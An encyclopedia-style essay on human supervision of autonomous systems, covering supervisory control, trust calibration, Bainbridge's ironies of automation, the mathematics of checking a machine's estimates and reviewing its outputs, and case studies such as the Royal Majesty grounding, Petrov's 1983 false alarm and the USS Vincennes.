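# What Human Operators Contribute to Autonomous Systems: Checking Estimates, Restoring Trust and Supplying Context

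## What operators of autonomous systems do

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human control. Aircraft autopilots, driverless taxis and military drones fit this description to some degree, and most still work with an operator, a person who supervises, directs or assists the machine while it is in use. Engineers, psychologists and military planners have offered several reasons for keeping an operator, three of which concern things the machine supposedly cannot do for itself.

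In a hypothetical case, a supervisor on the ground oversees a surveillance drone that flies itself along a route, computes its own position and labels the vehicles its camera picks up. The drone now reports that it is above a road junction. Ten minutes ago it labelled a farm truck as a military vehicle, and the supervisor caught the mistake. Meanwhile, headquarters has changed the purpose of the flight from finding vehicles to finding a safe road for civilians leaving the area, but nobody has entered the change into the drone's software.

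The supervisor can compare the reported position with evidence the drone did not use in its calculation, such as a church tower that appears both in the video and on a paper map. The supervisor can also decide how much to rely on the next vehicle label, and when to go back to accepting labels without checking them. The supervisor has also heard about the new purpose, and so can send the drone to look at roads instead. The general claim is that operators check a machine's estimates against the world, decide when people may rely on it again after a failure, and supply context that the machine state does not contain. An estimate here is the value a system computes for something it cannot know exactly. The machine state is everything the system represents about the world, itself and its task at a given moment.

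Each of these roles has its own literature. Work on checking estimates belongs mainly to navigation, process control and the study of attention. Psychologists who study automation have examined trust after a failure, while the argument about context comes from military doctrine and from research on people who overrule a computer's recommendation. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report by the U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, comes close to covering all three. It predicts that airmen will still have to set high-level goals, bring in knowledge from outside a system's design boundaries and deal with novel situations, and it treats trust as a further problem for them to manage. It also predicts that airmen will need to intervene less as the machines improve.

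Each role depends on two empirical claims, that the machine lacks something and that the operator can supply it. Either claim can be false while the other is true. If the drone already matches its camera picture to a stored map, the supervisor's look at the church tower may add very little. If the drone has no such check, but the supervisor sees only the drone's own position marker on a screen, the supervisor cannot provide the check either.

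### Supervisory control

Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, call the supervisor's job supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compared it to managing staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager.

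In the strict sense of supervisory control, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop by sensing its surroundings, acting on them and sensing the result. For example, when a gust pushes a drone sideways, the autopilot measures the drift and corrects it without anyone on the ground having to act. The broader sense also covers computers that condense data for a display, or turn an operator's command into detailed actions, without responding to feedback on their own.

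Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. The supervisor alternates quickly between monitoring and making small adjustments, takes longer to give new instructions after an intervention, and changes the plans only over a long period, using what they have learned. Checking the drone's position is part of monitoring. Redirecting the drone is an intervention, specifically an override, in which the operator replaces or cancels an action the machine has chosen. When supervisors decide whether to rely on the vehicle labels again, they draw on what they learned from earlier labels.

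A simple example of an override is an elevator operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing. The relay circuit can't detect the passenger, so the operator has information that it lacks. Sensors in the doorway now do much of that job, so the example also shows that an operator can lose this advantage as the system improves.

Sheridan and Hennessy reported in 1984 that the prevailing belief, based on expert opinion rather than measurement, was that human supervisors of complex processes were far better than any computer-based optimal controller in nonroutine circumstances. Part of the reason was that engineers could not write down the criteria for good control, or the system's equations, for such cases. This reason applies most directly to controllers built from explicit equations, and much less clearly to machines that learn from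 data.

An operator may have to approve each action, or may only monitor the machine and intervene if necessary. People in the field often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". If the operator does nothing, the machine waits under the first arrangement but goes ahead under the second, so an operator who is monitoring has to notice an error, understand it and stop it before the action is complete. An operator who approves everything without checking provides no more protection than one who monitors without paying attention.

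The US military is considering a shift in the operator's role from initiating actions to monitoring them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. The revised text describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, and it anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

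Planners also want each supervisor to oversee more machines. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) examined a US Defense Department plan for one person, aided by automation, to do work that then took two or three people, across several vehicles and missions. Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and concluded that existing displays and tools already failed to meet operators' needs. Earlier attempts to give each operator more vehicles, including one with the Predator drone, had limited success. Cook and Smallman expected future supervisors to spend their time keeping the automation in check and compensating for its limitations.

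### Levels of automation

Operators and autonomous systems can divide work in many ways between manual control and full autonomy. The U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist distinguished four components of any function: carrying out actions, monitoring the situation and combining information about it, generating options, and choosing between them. The common levels of autonomy differ in how they divide these components between the operator and the system.

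| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | No part of the task | Everything |
| Implementation aiding | Carries out tasks | Makes all the decisions |
| Situation awareness support | Combines data into a picture of the situation | Decides and acts |
| Decision aiding | Lists options and ranks them | Chooses |
| Supervisory control | Takes in information, decides and acts | Sets goals and intervenes if needed |
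| Full autonomy | Controls the whole function | Cannot guide it or intervene |

A level of autonomy applies to a function, not to a whole machine. The drone in the example navigates under supervisory control, but its vehicle labels may serve only as advice to the supervisor. The F-16 fighter has a human pilot but also a fully autonomous function, which detects an impending crash into the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, and returns the aircraft to the pilot with its wings level.

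*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the automation scale for road vehicles, which runs from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the human drives with support such as automatic braking or lane centering. At level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions but may prompt the human to take over. A level 4 car may have no steering wheel or pedals, and a level 5 car can drive safely in all conditions.

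Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do, as well as replacing some of it. The scales described above can instead give the impression that it only removes tasks. The Air Force report gave examples from earlier research. People keep track of a situation more easily when a machine gathers information or executes tasks than when it generates the options or picks one. They are also more likely to make a mistake if they see a faulty recommendation before deciding. A system that criticizes a plan after the person has made it largely avoids this bias.

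### Calibration, trust and reliance

The word "calibration" has two easily confused meanings in this field. The first is correcting a machine's estimate, or its stated confidence, by comparing it with independent evidence. If a drone's estimated position is 200 metres off, the supervisor can enter a better one. If the drone attaches 90 per cent confidence to each of a hundred vehicle labels and only 70 are right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high for labels of that kind.

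In trust calibration, operators adjust their own trust, which they can do without correcting the machine. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, traced the idea to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that supervisors must learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly. For example, a supervisor who has learned that a classifier is right about 70 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated classifier. Conversely, if engineers fixed the classifier overnight, a supervisor who remembered the old errors might go on discounting its labels for weeks.

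In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will further someone's goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable if the agent fails. Someone who is certain of the outcome, or has nothing to lose by it, doesn't need trust. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also consider how finely trust follows changes in capability (its resolution) and whether it attaches to particular functions (its specificity). A supervisor who doubts everything a drone reports because it mislabelled one vehicle shows low specificity, since the error may not affect navigation.

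Reliance is the operator's behaviour towards the machine's output, which can mean accepting, monitoring, checking or rejecting it. Lee and See placed trust and reliance in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, Hobbs and colleagues noted that people with a very high workload tend to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it. A rise in trust on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that people will use the machine more, or use it better.

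Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, but Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, whatever the actual level. Operators can therefore trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship eventually ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call the first kind of error misuse and the second disuse.

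An operator with well-calibrated trust in a machine must still decide whether to accept its output in each case. Cancro and colleagues observe that if a classifier was right in 99 per cent of its tests, the operator still cannot tell whether the present case is the one in a hundred where it is wrong, or whether the case resembles the test cases at all. They call this case-by-case decision to accept or override "trust calibration", but in Lee and See's terms it is a decision about reliance.

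### Bainbridge's ironies

All three roles assume a capable operator. The best-known argument that automation undermines this capability comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about the process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to eliminate them. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody could think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often gets little support in doing them. They include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

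Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners make the output swing around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. The knowledge needed to diagnose faults also fades, and it develops only through practice with feedback. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn it, but an operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do so. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

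Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

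Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for a human operator. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than people do, so the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to judge them.

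Bainbridge's suggested remedies include a short period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony.

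Bainbridge based the paper's argument on other researchers' studies and on plant practice, not on a new experiment. The argument has still held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) used "irony" to mean a solution that increases the problem, and extended the idea to the standard approaches of human factors, including training, procedures and design. If they are right, some of Bainbridge's remedies may need the same scrutiny.

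Bainbridge's argument supports the claim that these tasks need an operator, since designers left them to people because they could not automate them. It also casts doubt on whether the operator can do them, more for some roles than for others.

The "impossible task" objection to having operators check estimates is strongest when the operator would have to redo the computer's work. A supervisor who checks a drone's position by looking for a church tower isn't recomputing that position, and so doesn't need to be better at arithmetic than the drone. But the supervisor still has to pay attention, and after two hundred flights with a correct position, few people will still be looking for the tower.

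To decide whether to rely on a machine again after a failure, operators need to know how the process behaves when it is working normally, and they learn much of this by controlling the process themselves. Operators of reliable machines also see few failures, so they have little chance to learn what a real recovery looks like.

A lack of flying practice only partly weakens a supervisor's ability to supply context. A supervisor who rarely flies can still understand a message from headquarters that the mission's purpose has changed. Acting on it is harder, because the supervisor must know what the drone is doing now and what a new instruction will disrupt. A supervisor watching six drones when the message arrives may understand at once that the old plan is wrong, but still need several minutes to work out what to change.

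## Checking a machine's estimates against the world

A supervisor who compares a drone's reported position with a church tower on a map is taking what navigators call a fix, a position worked out from something outside the vehicle's own calculations. A fix is most useful when it is accurate and doesn't share a source of error with the machine's estimate. If the two share an error, an operator can check repeatedly without detecting it.

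### How a machine can be wrong and confident

Navigation software usually attaches an uncertainty to each estimate, expressed as a standard deviation or its square, the variance. If a system reports a position with a standard deviation of 0.1 mile, and its errors follow a bell curve, the true position should lie within 0.2 mile of the reported one about 95 per cent of the time. The system calculates the standard deviation from a model of its sensors that engineers wrote in advance, because it can't measure its error without knowing the true position. If the model is wrong, the standard deviation may be wrong too.

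The model can fail when a sensor is biased. Suppose a drone's altimeter reads 30 metres too high on average, with a random scatter of 10 metres. Averaging a hundred readings cuts the scatter to 1 metre but does not reduce the bias. If the model allows for scatter but not for bias, the drone will report its altitude with a standard deviation of 1 metre while being about 30 metres wrong, and more readings from the same altimeter will shrink that standard deviation without correcting the error.

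Drift has a similar effect. In dead reckoning, a navigator or a computer starts from a known position and adds up the distance and direction travelled since. A steady sideways current of half a knot that the instruments don't register will carry a ship half a nautical mile off its calculated position every hour, or 12 in a day. A careful designer makes the reported uncertainty grow with the time since the last outside reference. Otherwise it stays small while the error grows.

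Machines that learn from examples can also give a high probability to a wrong answer when they are shown something outside their training. A classifier trained to sort vehicles into trucks and tanks typically turns its internal scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. If the camera picks up a combine harvester, the classifier has to divide that 100 per cent between truck and tank, and it may give one of them a very high share. Older rule-based software has a similar problem. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006), which introduced a NATO group's work on unmanned vehicles, used the term "automation brittleness" for decision aids that cannot resolve unforeseen circumstances because their designers fix the algorithms early on.

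Software can detect some of these errors without outside help. A simple test will reject an altimeter reading that jumps 500 metres in a second, because the drone cannot climb that fast. Other errors cannot be detected from the readings alone. For example, a ship's compass and speed log may give the same readings whether the ship has sailed through still water to position A or been carried by a steady current to position B. Any program that uses only those readings must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Even a cleverer program would need an input that differs between A and B, such as a landmark, a radio signal or the depth of the water.

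### How far a fix should move the estimate

Suppose the machine's estimate is m, with variance P, and the operator's fix is z, with variance R. A computer can combine them by moving the estimate part of the way towards the fix:

new estimate = m + K(z − m)

The weight K lies between 0 and 1. If both sources are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the new estimate is (1 − K)²P + K²R. The value of K that makes this as small as possible is

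K = P/(P + R)

and the new variance is then (1 − K)P. This is the one-dimensional case of the Kalman filter, a standard method of combining measurements in navigation. When the machine is much less certain than the operator, K is close to 1 and the fix dominates. When the machine is much more certain, K is close to 0.

The formula uses the machine's reported uncertainty, which may have little to do with its actual error. Suppose a ship's computer is 17 miles off but reports a standard deviation of 0.1 mile, and an officer takes a landmark fix with a standard deviation of 0.5 mile. P is 0.01 and R is 0.25, so K is 0.01/0.26, or about 0.04. The estimate moves 0.65 mile towards the fix and is still more than 16 miles wrong, yet the reported standard deviation falls to 0.098 mile. The table shows how the result changes with the machine's reported uncertainty, assuming the fix is exactly right.

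| Machine's reported standard deviation (miles) | Weight on the fix, K | Estimate moves (miles) | Error left (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 16.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 16.8 | 0.2 |

Repeated fixes correct the error only slowly. If the ship's error stays the same, n equally good fixes have a combined weight of n/(n + 25) in this example. The officer would need 25 fixes to correct half the error, which takes more than a day at one fix an hour.

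The officer should instead reset the estimate by discarding the machine's position and starting again from the fix, with the fix's own variance. The reason is the size of the disagreement. If both reported uncertainties were right, the gap between estimate and fix would have a standard deviation of √0.26, or about 0.5 mile. The actual gap of 17 miles is more than 30 times that, so at least one of the reported uncertainties must be badly wrong. Some automatic systems apply a similar test but reject the reading rather than the estimate when the two are too far apart, which in this case would discard the correct position.

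When the machine's position and the officer's are far apart, either could be wrong. The 0.5-mile figure covers ordinary errors in measuring a landmark's direction and distance, but an officer who mistakes one buoy for another can be off by many miles. So before resetting the machine's position, the officer needs a second piece of evidence, such as another landmark or a depth reading, that would differ between the two positions.

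### When the check comes from the machine itself

The formula for K assumes that the errors of the machine and the operator are unrelated. To see what happens otherwise, take two estimates with the same variance s² and a correlation r between their errors. The variance of their average is

s²(1 + r)/2

Averaging two equally precise estimates halves the variance if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but reduces it by only 5 per cent if r = 0.9. If r = 1, averaging does not reduce the variance at all, as when an operator reads a position off the machine's own display and reports it back as a fix.

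Such a fix can also do harm if the computer treats it as independent. The fix matches the estimate exactly, so the estimate stays the same, but the computer reduces its reported uncertainty. If it started with a standard deviation of 0.1 mile and accepted 33 hourly fixes copied from its own screen, it would then report about 0.017 mile, or some 30 metres, regardless of where the ship really was.

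Remote operators are especially prone to this problem because much of what they know about a vehicle comes from the vehicle itself. Draper and colleagues described a "keyhole perspective" that results when a weak data link or incomplete sensor coverage limits the operator's view. They also pointed out that a ground crew may have access to more sources of information than an onboard crew, if the displays are well designed. A drone supervisor with a separate map or a phone line to people near the road junction is more likely to find an independent check than one with a sharper picture from the drone.

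### People as sensors

Robotics researchers have developed ways for a computer to weigh a person's observations alongside its own sensor data. *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018) calls such people "human sensors" and applies the idea to searches with small drones, in which operators describe in plain words where a survivor might be.

The computer starts with a map of the probability that the target is in each place. For each place, it also needs the probability that the operator would make a given remark if the target were there. It multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are four zones, each with a 25 per cent chance of containing the target, and the operator says that the target is near the lake. If the operator would say this 80 per cent of the time when the target was in the lake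 zone, and 10 per cent of the time when it was in any other zone, the probability for the lake zone rises to 73 per cent. With the method in the 2018 paper, the computer also chooses what to ask the operator and where to fly next. The operator doesn't have to steer or plan, and the search continues even if the operator says nothing.

A robot that uses a person as a sensor needs a specification for that person, as it would for any other sensor. *HARPS* (2021), a planning method for robots that can question people, includes figures for the person's accuracy and for the chance of getting an answer. The robot can then choose a combined action, such as moving north while asking whether the target is south of a lake. The method makes the convenient simplification that the chance of an answer is constant and known in advance, but a supervisor with six drones will probably answer less often when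 several need help at once.

*Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (2025) compared searches that used a person's descriptions, a robot's sensors, both, or neither. Using both significantly improved performance. In missions that took fewer steps, the descriptions alone did better than the sensors alone and nearly as well as the two together, apparently because the person could describe the target's location clearly. The sensors helped fill the gaps where a description was vague.

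The computer starts these searches with high uncertainty, so P in the navigation formula is large and the person's information carries a lot of weight. The results support using people to narrow down an open question, but they are much weaker evidence that the same method would correct a machine whose estimate is wrong when its stated uncertainty is low.

This research also assumes independence. *HARPS* treats the human's and the robot's observations as independent once the true state of the world is given. *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (2023) makes a similar assumption because the team members do not exchange information. However, its operators mark the target on a tablet that shows images from the drones' own cameras. If a camera points two degrees to the left of the direction recorded in the software, the automatic measurement and the operator's mark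 will both be off in the same direction. The operator can still correct errors that arise after the camera takes the picture by interpreting the same image afresh, for example by seeing that a "military vehicle" is a farm truck.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the night of 10 June 1995, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The cable to the GPS antenna had separated at its connector.

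Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning. It chirped for one second, showed "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high, and kept sending positions to the autopilot. The autopilot's designers had not expected a device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send anything but satellite positions, and the software did not detect the change. For the next 33 hours, the ship steered by positions calculated without accounting for the wind and current that were pushing it west-southwest. An average drift of half a knot would account for the 17-mile error.

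To detect bad positions, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same gyrocompass and speed data. They produced practically the same wrong position, so the alarm did not sound.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots would repeat any error in the estimate they were meant to check. The bridge also had a working Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. It showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two receivers. The chief officer testified to comparing them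 at 5 and 6 p.m. and finding their readings about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far the ship had drifted by then.

Some of the evidence that seemed to come from outside also depended on the GPS receiver. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target at roughly the time, bearing and distance expected for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from identifying it by eye. The radar worked independently of the GPS receiver, but the chief officer used the GPS position to decide what the radar had found. On the next watch, the second officer did not see the following buoy but told the master that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. The master therefore heard of two buoys that seemed to confirm the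 ship's position, but both reports depended on the failed receiver.

Truly independent evidence was also available. Lookouts reported high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but took no action. Someone had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3, which made it useless. The NTSB thought the usual setting might have alerted the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The accident supports the argument for an outside check but gives little reason to expect that people who can make one will. Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over conflicting evidence.

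### Petrov and the false missile warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow received a satellite warning that the United States had launched a missile. The system then reported four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command, was responsible for validating such warnings and judged these to be false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, argued that sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its infrared sensors. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the sensors. On this account, all five apparent launches came from the same satellite as different clouds began to reflect the light,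 so they were not independent evidence of an attack.

Petrov could not look at Montana from another angle, so he compared the report with his expectation that the United States would start a war with a massive strike, not five missiles. This is legitimate evidence. Suppose someone thinks that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, but that nine false alarms in ten would show so few. For that person, the small number counts 90 to 1 in favour of a false alarm. Those figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. An attacker might well open with a few missiles aimed at command centres, in which case Petrov's rule would have given the wrong answer.

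Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that Petrov doubted the satellite technology, and that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar was an independent source, but the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first. Forden and colleagues put the warning time at perhaps 30 minutes from the satellites and 15 from the radar, so for roughly the first 15 minutes the radar would have shown nothing even during a real attack. Doubt about the satellites was reasonable, since *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* concludes that the system appears able to detect a massive attack but is not dependable for individual launches.

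It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, because other command centres would also have assessed the alarm before anyone launched a missile. He did correctly reject a machine's report by using knowledge the machine did not have, but one success can't show how often such judgements are right.

An American false alarm four years earlier provides a clearer example of an outside check. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet attack into a warning computer in Colorado. According to Forden and colleagues, US leaders discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw data from early-warning satellites and found no launches. Because the tape had not affected the satellites, the leaders could check the warning without guessing how the Soviet Union would begin a war.

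### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that the ship's computer tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to about 13,500 feet. The ship's radar and combat system, Aegis, had collected accurate data throughout.

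The crew of the Vincennes had about seven minutes between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire, and they were fighting Iranian gunboats throughout. Early on, an operator reported a military identification signal and labelled the aircraft an F-14. The signal probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, which was both a military and a civilian airfield. The equipment picked up signals at a range that the operator had to adjust by hand, and it may still have been set to the airfield after the airliner had left.

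In the last minute or so, a petty officer who coordinated tactical information repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing altitude. The petty officer's console would have shown it climbing. The officer who passed the reports on to the captain had a similar console but did not look at it. Three other crew members supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached it independently. If four reports each have error variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation r, the error variance of their average is s²(1 + 3r)/4. When people have all heard the same shouted message, r may be close to 1, and the average of four reports is then little more accurate than a single report.

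Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested that stress had led the petty officer to misperceive data that did not fit the expected attack. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, gives another explanation. The captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. But the computer had by then reassigned that number to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, and the airliner had become track 4131. If Cox is right, the altitude data and the answer were both correct for track 4474, but the answer described the jet instead of the airliner.

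Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it settled the decision, given the other signs of a threat and the lack of time. The head of US Central Command wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

A better check was available on another American ship, the frigate Sides. Its captain saw on the ship's own radar that the aircraft was climbing. The aircraft gave off no emissions typical of an F-14, and it did not react when the Sides pointed a missile radar at it. The captain concluded that it was an airliner. Cox writes that the captain did not pass this on because the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, presumably had a better picture.

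The officers of the Royal Majesty could have saved the ship by replacing a bad estimate with a position from an independent receiver. A similar reset based on the altitude reports on the Vincennes would have been wrong, because those reports had no independent source. At best they were a faulty reading of data that the ship already had, and the remedy was to look at the display again. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen in front of the captain, who could then have seen the altitude trend without relying on a spoken report.

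### Machines that check themselves

Engineers can often give a machine evidence from outside its own calculation by adding another sensor. The Royal Majesty's autopilot received positions from both the GPS and the Loran-C receiver, but its designers had it use only one at a time and never compare the two. An automatic comparison would have exposed the error within hours, without depending on anyone's attention. The autopilot's manufacturer had suggested something similar in the manual, warning that navigators might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system and proposing that the next stage of development should automate the supervision itself. The Soviet Union also added a sensor after the 1983 alarm. According to Forden and colleagues, it apparently began keeping a backup satellite in a different kind of orbit in 1984, so that at least one of two viewing angles would always be free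 of reflections.

With enough extra measurements, software can identify the source of a fault as well as detect it. A GPS receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and the time. With a fifth it can detect that one signal is inconsistent with the rest, and with a sixth it can usually identify the faulty one. This protection fails when the faults have a common cause, such as a transmitter that imitates all the satellites consistently or a faulty cable that carries every signal. It also fails if the software doesn't use the spare sensor, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where a flight-control function acted on one sensor at a time.

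Machines can also calibrate themselves, within limits. A ship's computer can compare its GPS track with its dead-reckoned track, estimate the current from the difference, and keep correcting for that current if the GPS later fails. Similarly, engineers can use examples with known answers to correct a classifier's confidence scores. Both methods depend on an earlier check against an outside reference, and they work as long as conditions stay the same.

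Conformal prediction, a statistical method, attaches a guarantee to this kind of calibration. Suppose engineers know both the machine's estimate and the true position in 99 past cases. They sort the 99 errors by size and take the 90th smallest, say 0.15 mile. The machine then reports each new estimate plus or minus 0.15 mile. If the next case comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls among the smallest 90 is at least 90 per cent. The guarantee holds even if the errors do not follow a bell curve or the machine's model is poor, though a poor model leads to a wider range.

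The guarantee holds only if the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. A broken antenna violates this condition. If all 99 calibration cases came from voyages with a working GPS receiver, the machine will go on reporting a range of 0.15 mile when its estimate is 17 miles off. Unfamiliar weather or an adversary who jams the signals can have the same effect. These are also the situations where people most want an operator to check the machine.

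Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If a drone makes nine-tenths of its flights by day, its estimates could include the true position 95 per cent of the time by day and only 45 per cent of the time at night, and still reach 90 per cent overall. An operator who relied on the overall figure at night would be badly misled. Engineers can calibrate day and night flights separately, but only if they know in advance that the distinction matters and have enough night flights to learn from.

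Adaptive versions of the method cope better with changing conditions. They widen the range after each miss and narrow it after a run of successes, so the share of misses approaches the target over time. This requires the software to receive the true answer after each prediction. A system that forecasts electricity demand gets the answer within hours. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had no true positions to compare with its estimates after the antenna failed, although the Loran-C receiver on the same bridge could have provided them.

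## How well operators notice machine errors

A supervisor with a good map can correct a drone's position, but only after suspecting that it is wrong. Often the operator has the simpler job of accepting or rejecting a machine's output, such as the label "military vehicle". The value of this review depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the operator rejects wrong outputs, and how often the operator rejects correct ones.

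### When review lowers accuracy

The machine's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the operator rejects.

Suppose a classifier labels every vehicle as either civilian or military and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A supervisor reviews all the labels and switches 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones to the other label. Out of 10,000 labels, 500 are wrong. The supervisor corrects 300 of these but also introduces errors into 475 of the 9,500 right labels. Accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 93.25 per cent, even though the supervisor catches most of the machine's errors and seldom rejects a correct label.

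In general, review corrects a share ed of all cases and spoils a share (1 − e)f. It raises accuracy only if the first is larger than the second, which means that

d/f > (1 − e)/e

The ratio d/f shows how selective the operator is. In the example it is 12, below the break-even value of 19. The table gives the break-even value for other machines and the highest false rejection rate that an operator who detects 60 per cent of errors can have without lowering accuracy.

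| Machine error rate, e | Break-even d/f | Highest f when d is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

Reviewers therefore need to be more selective when the machine is more accurate. The supervisor in the example would improve a classifier that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, correcting 12 errors and introducing 9. If a software update then halved the classifier's error rate and the supervisor kept working in the same way, they would introduce more errors than they corrected.

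Operators can become more selective by rejecting only the outputs they find most suspicious. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory distinguishes people's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to report a difference. Its standard model assumes that an operator's suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, with a higher average, for wrong ones. On that model, a supervisor who catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct outputs could cut wrong rejections to 0.6 per cent, but would then catch only 27 per cent of errors. With this stricter threshold, review would raise accuracy slightly, to about 95.8 per cent. If the classifier were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, even the best threshold would let this supervisor remove only about one error in thirty, after subtracting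 the new errors from rejecting correct outputs.

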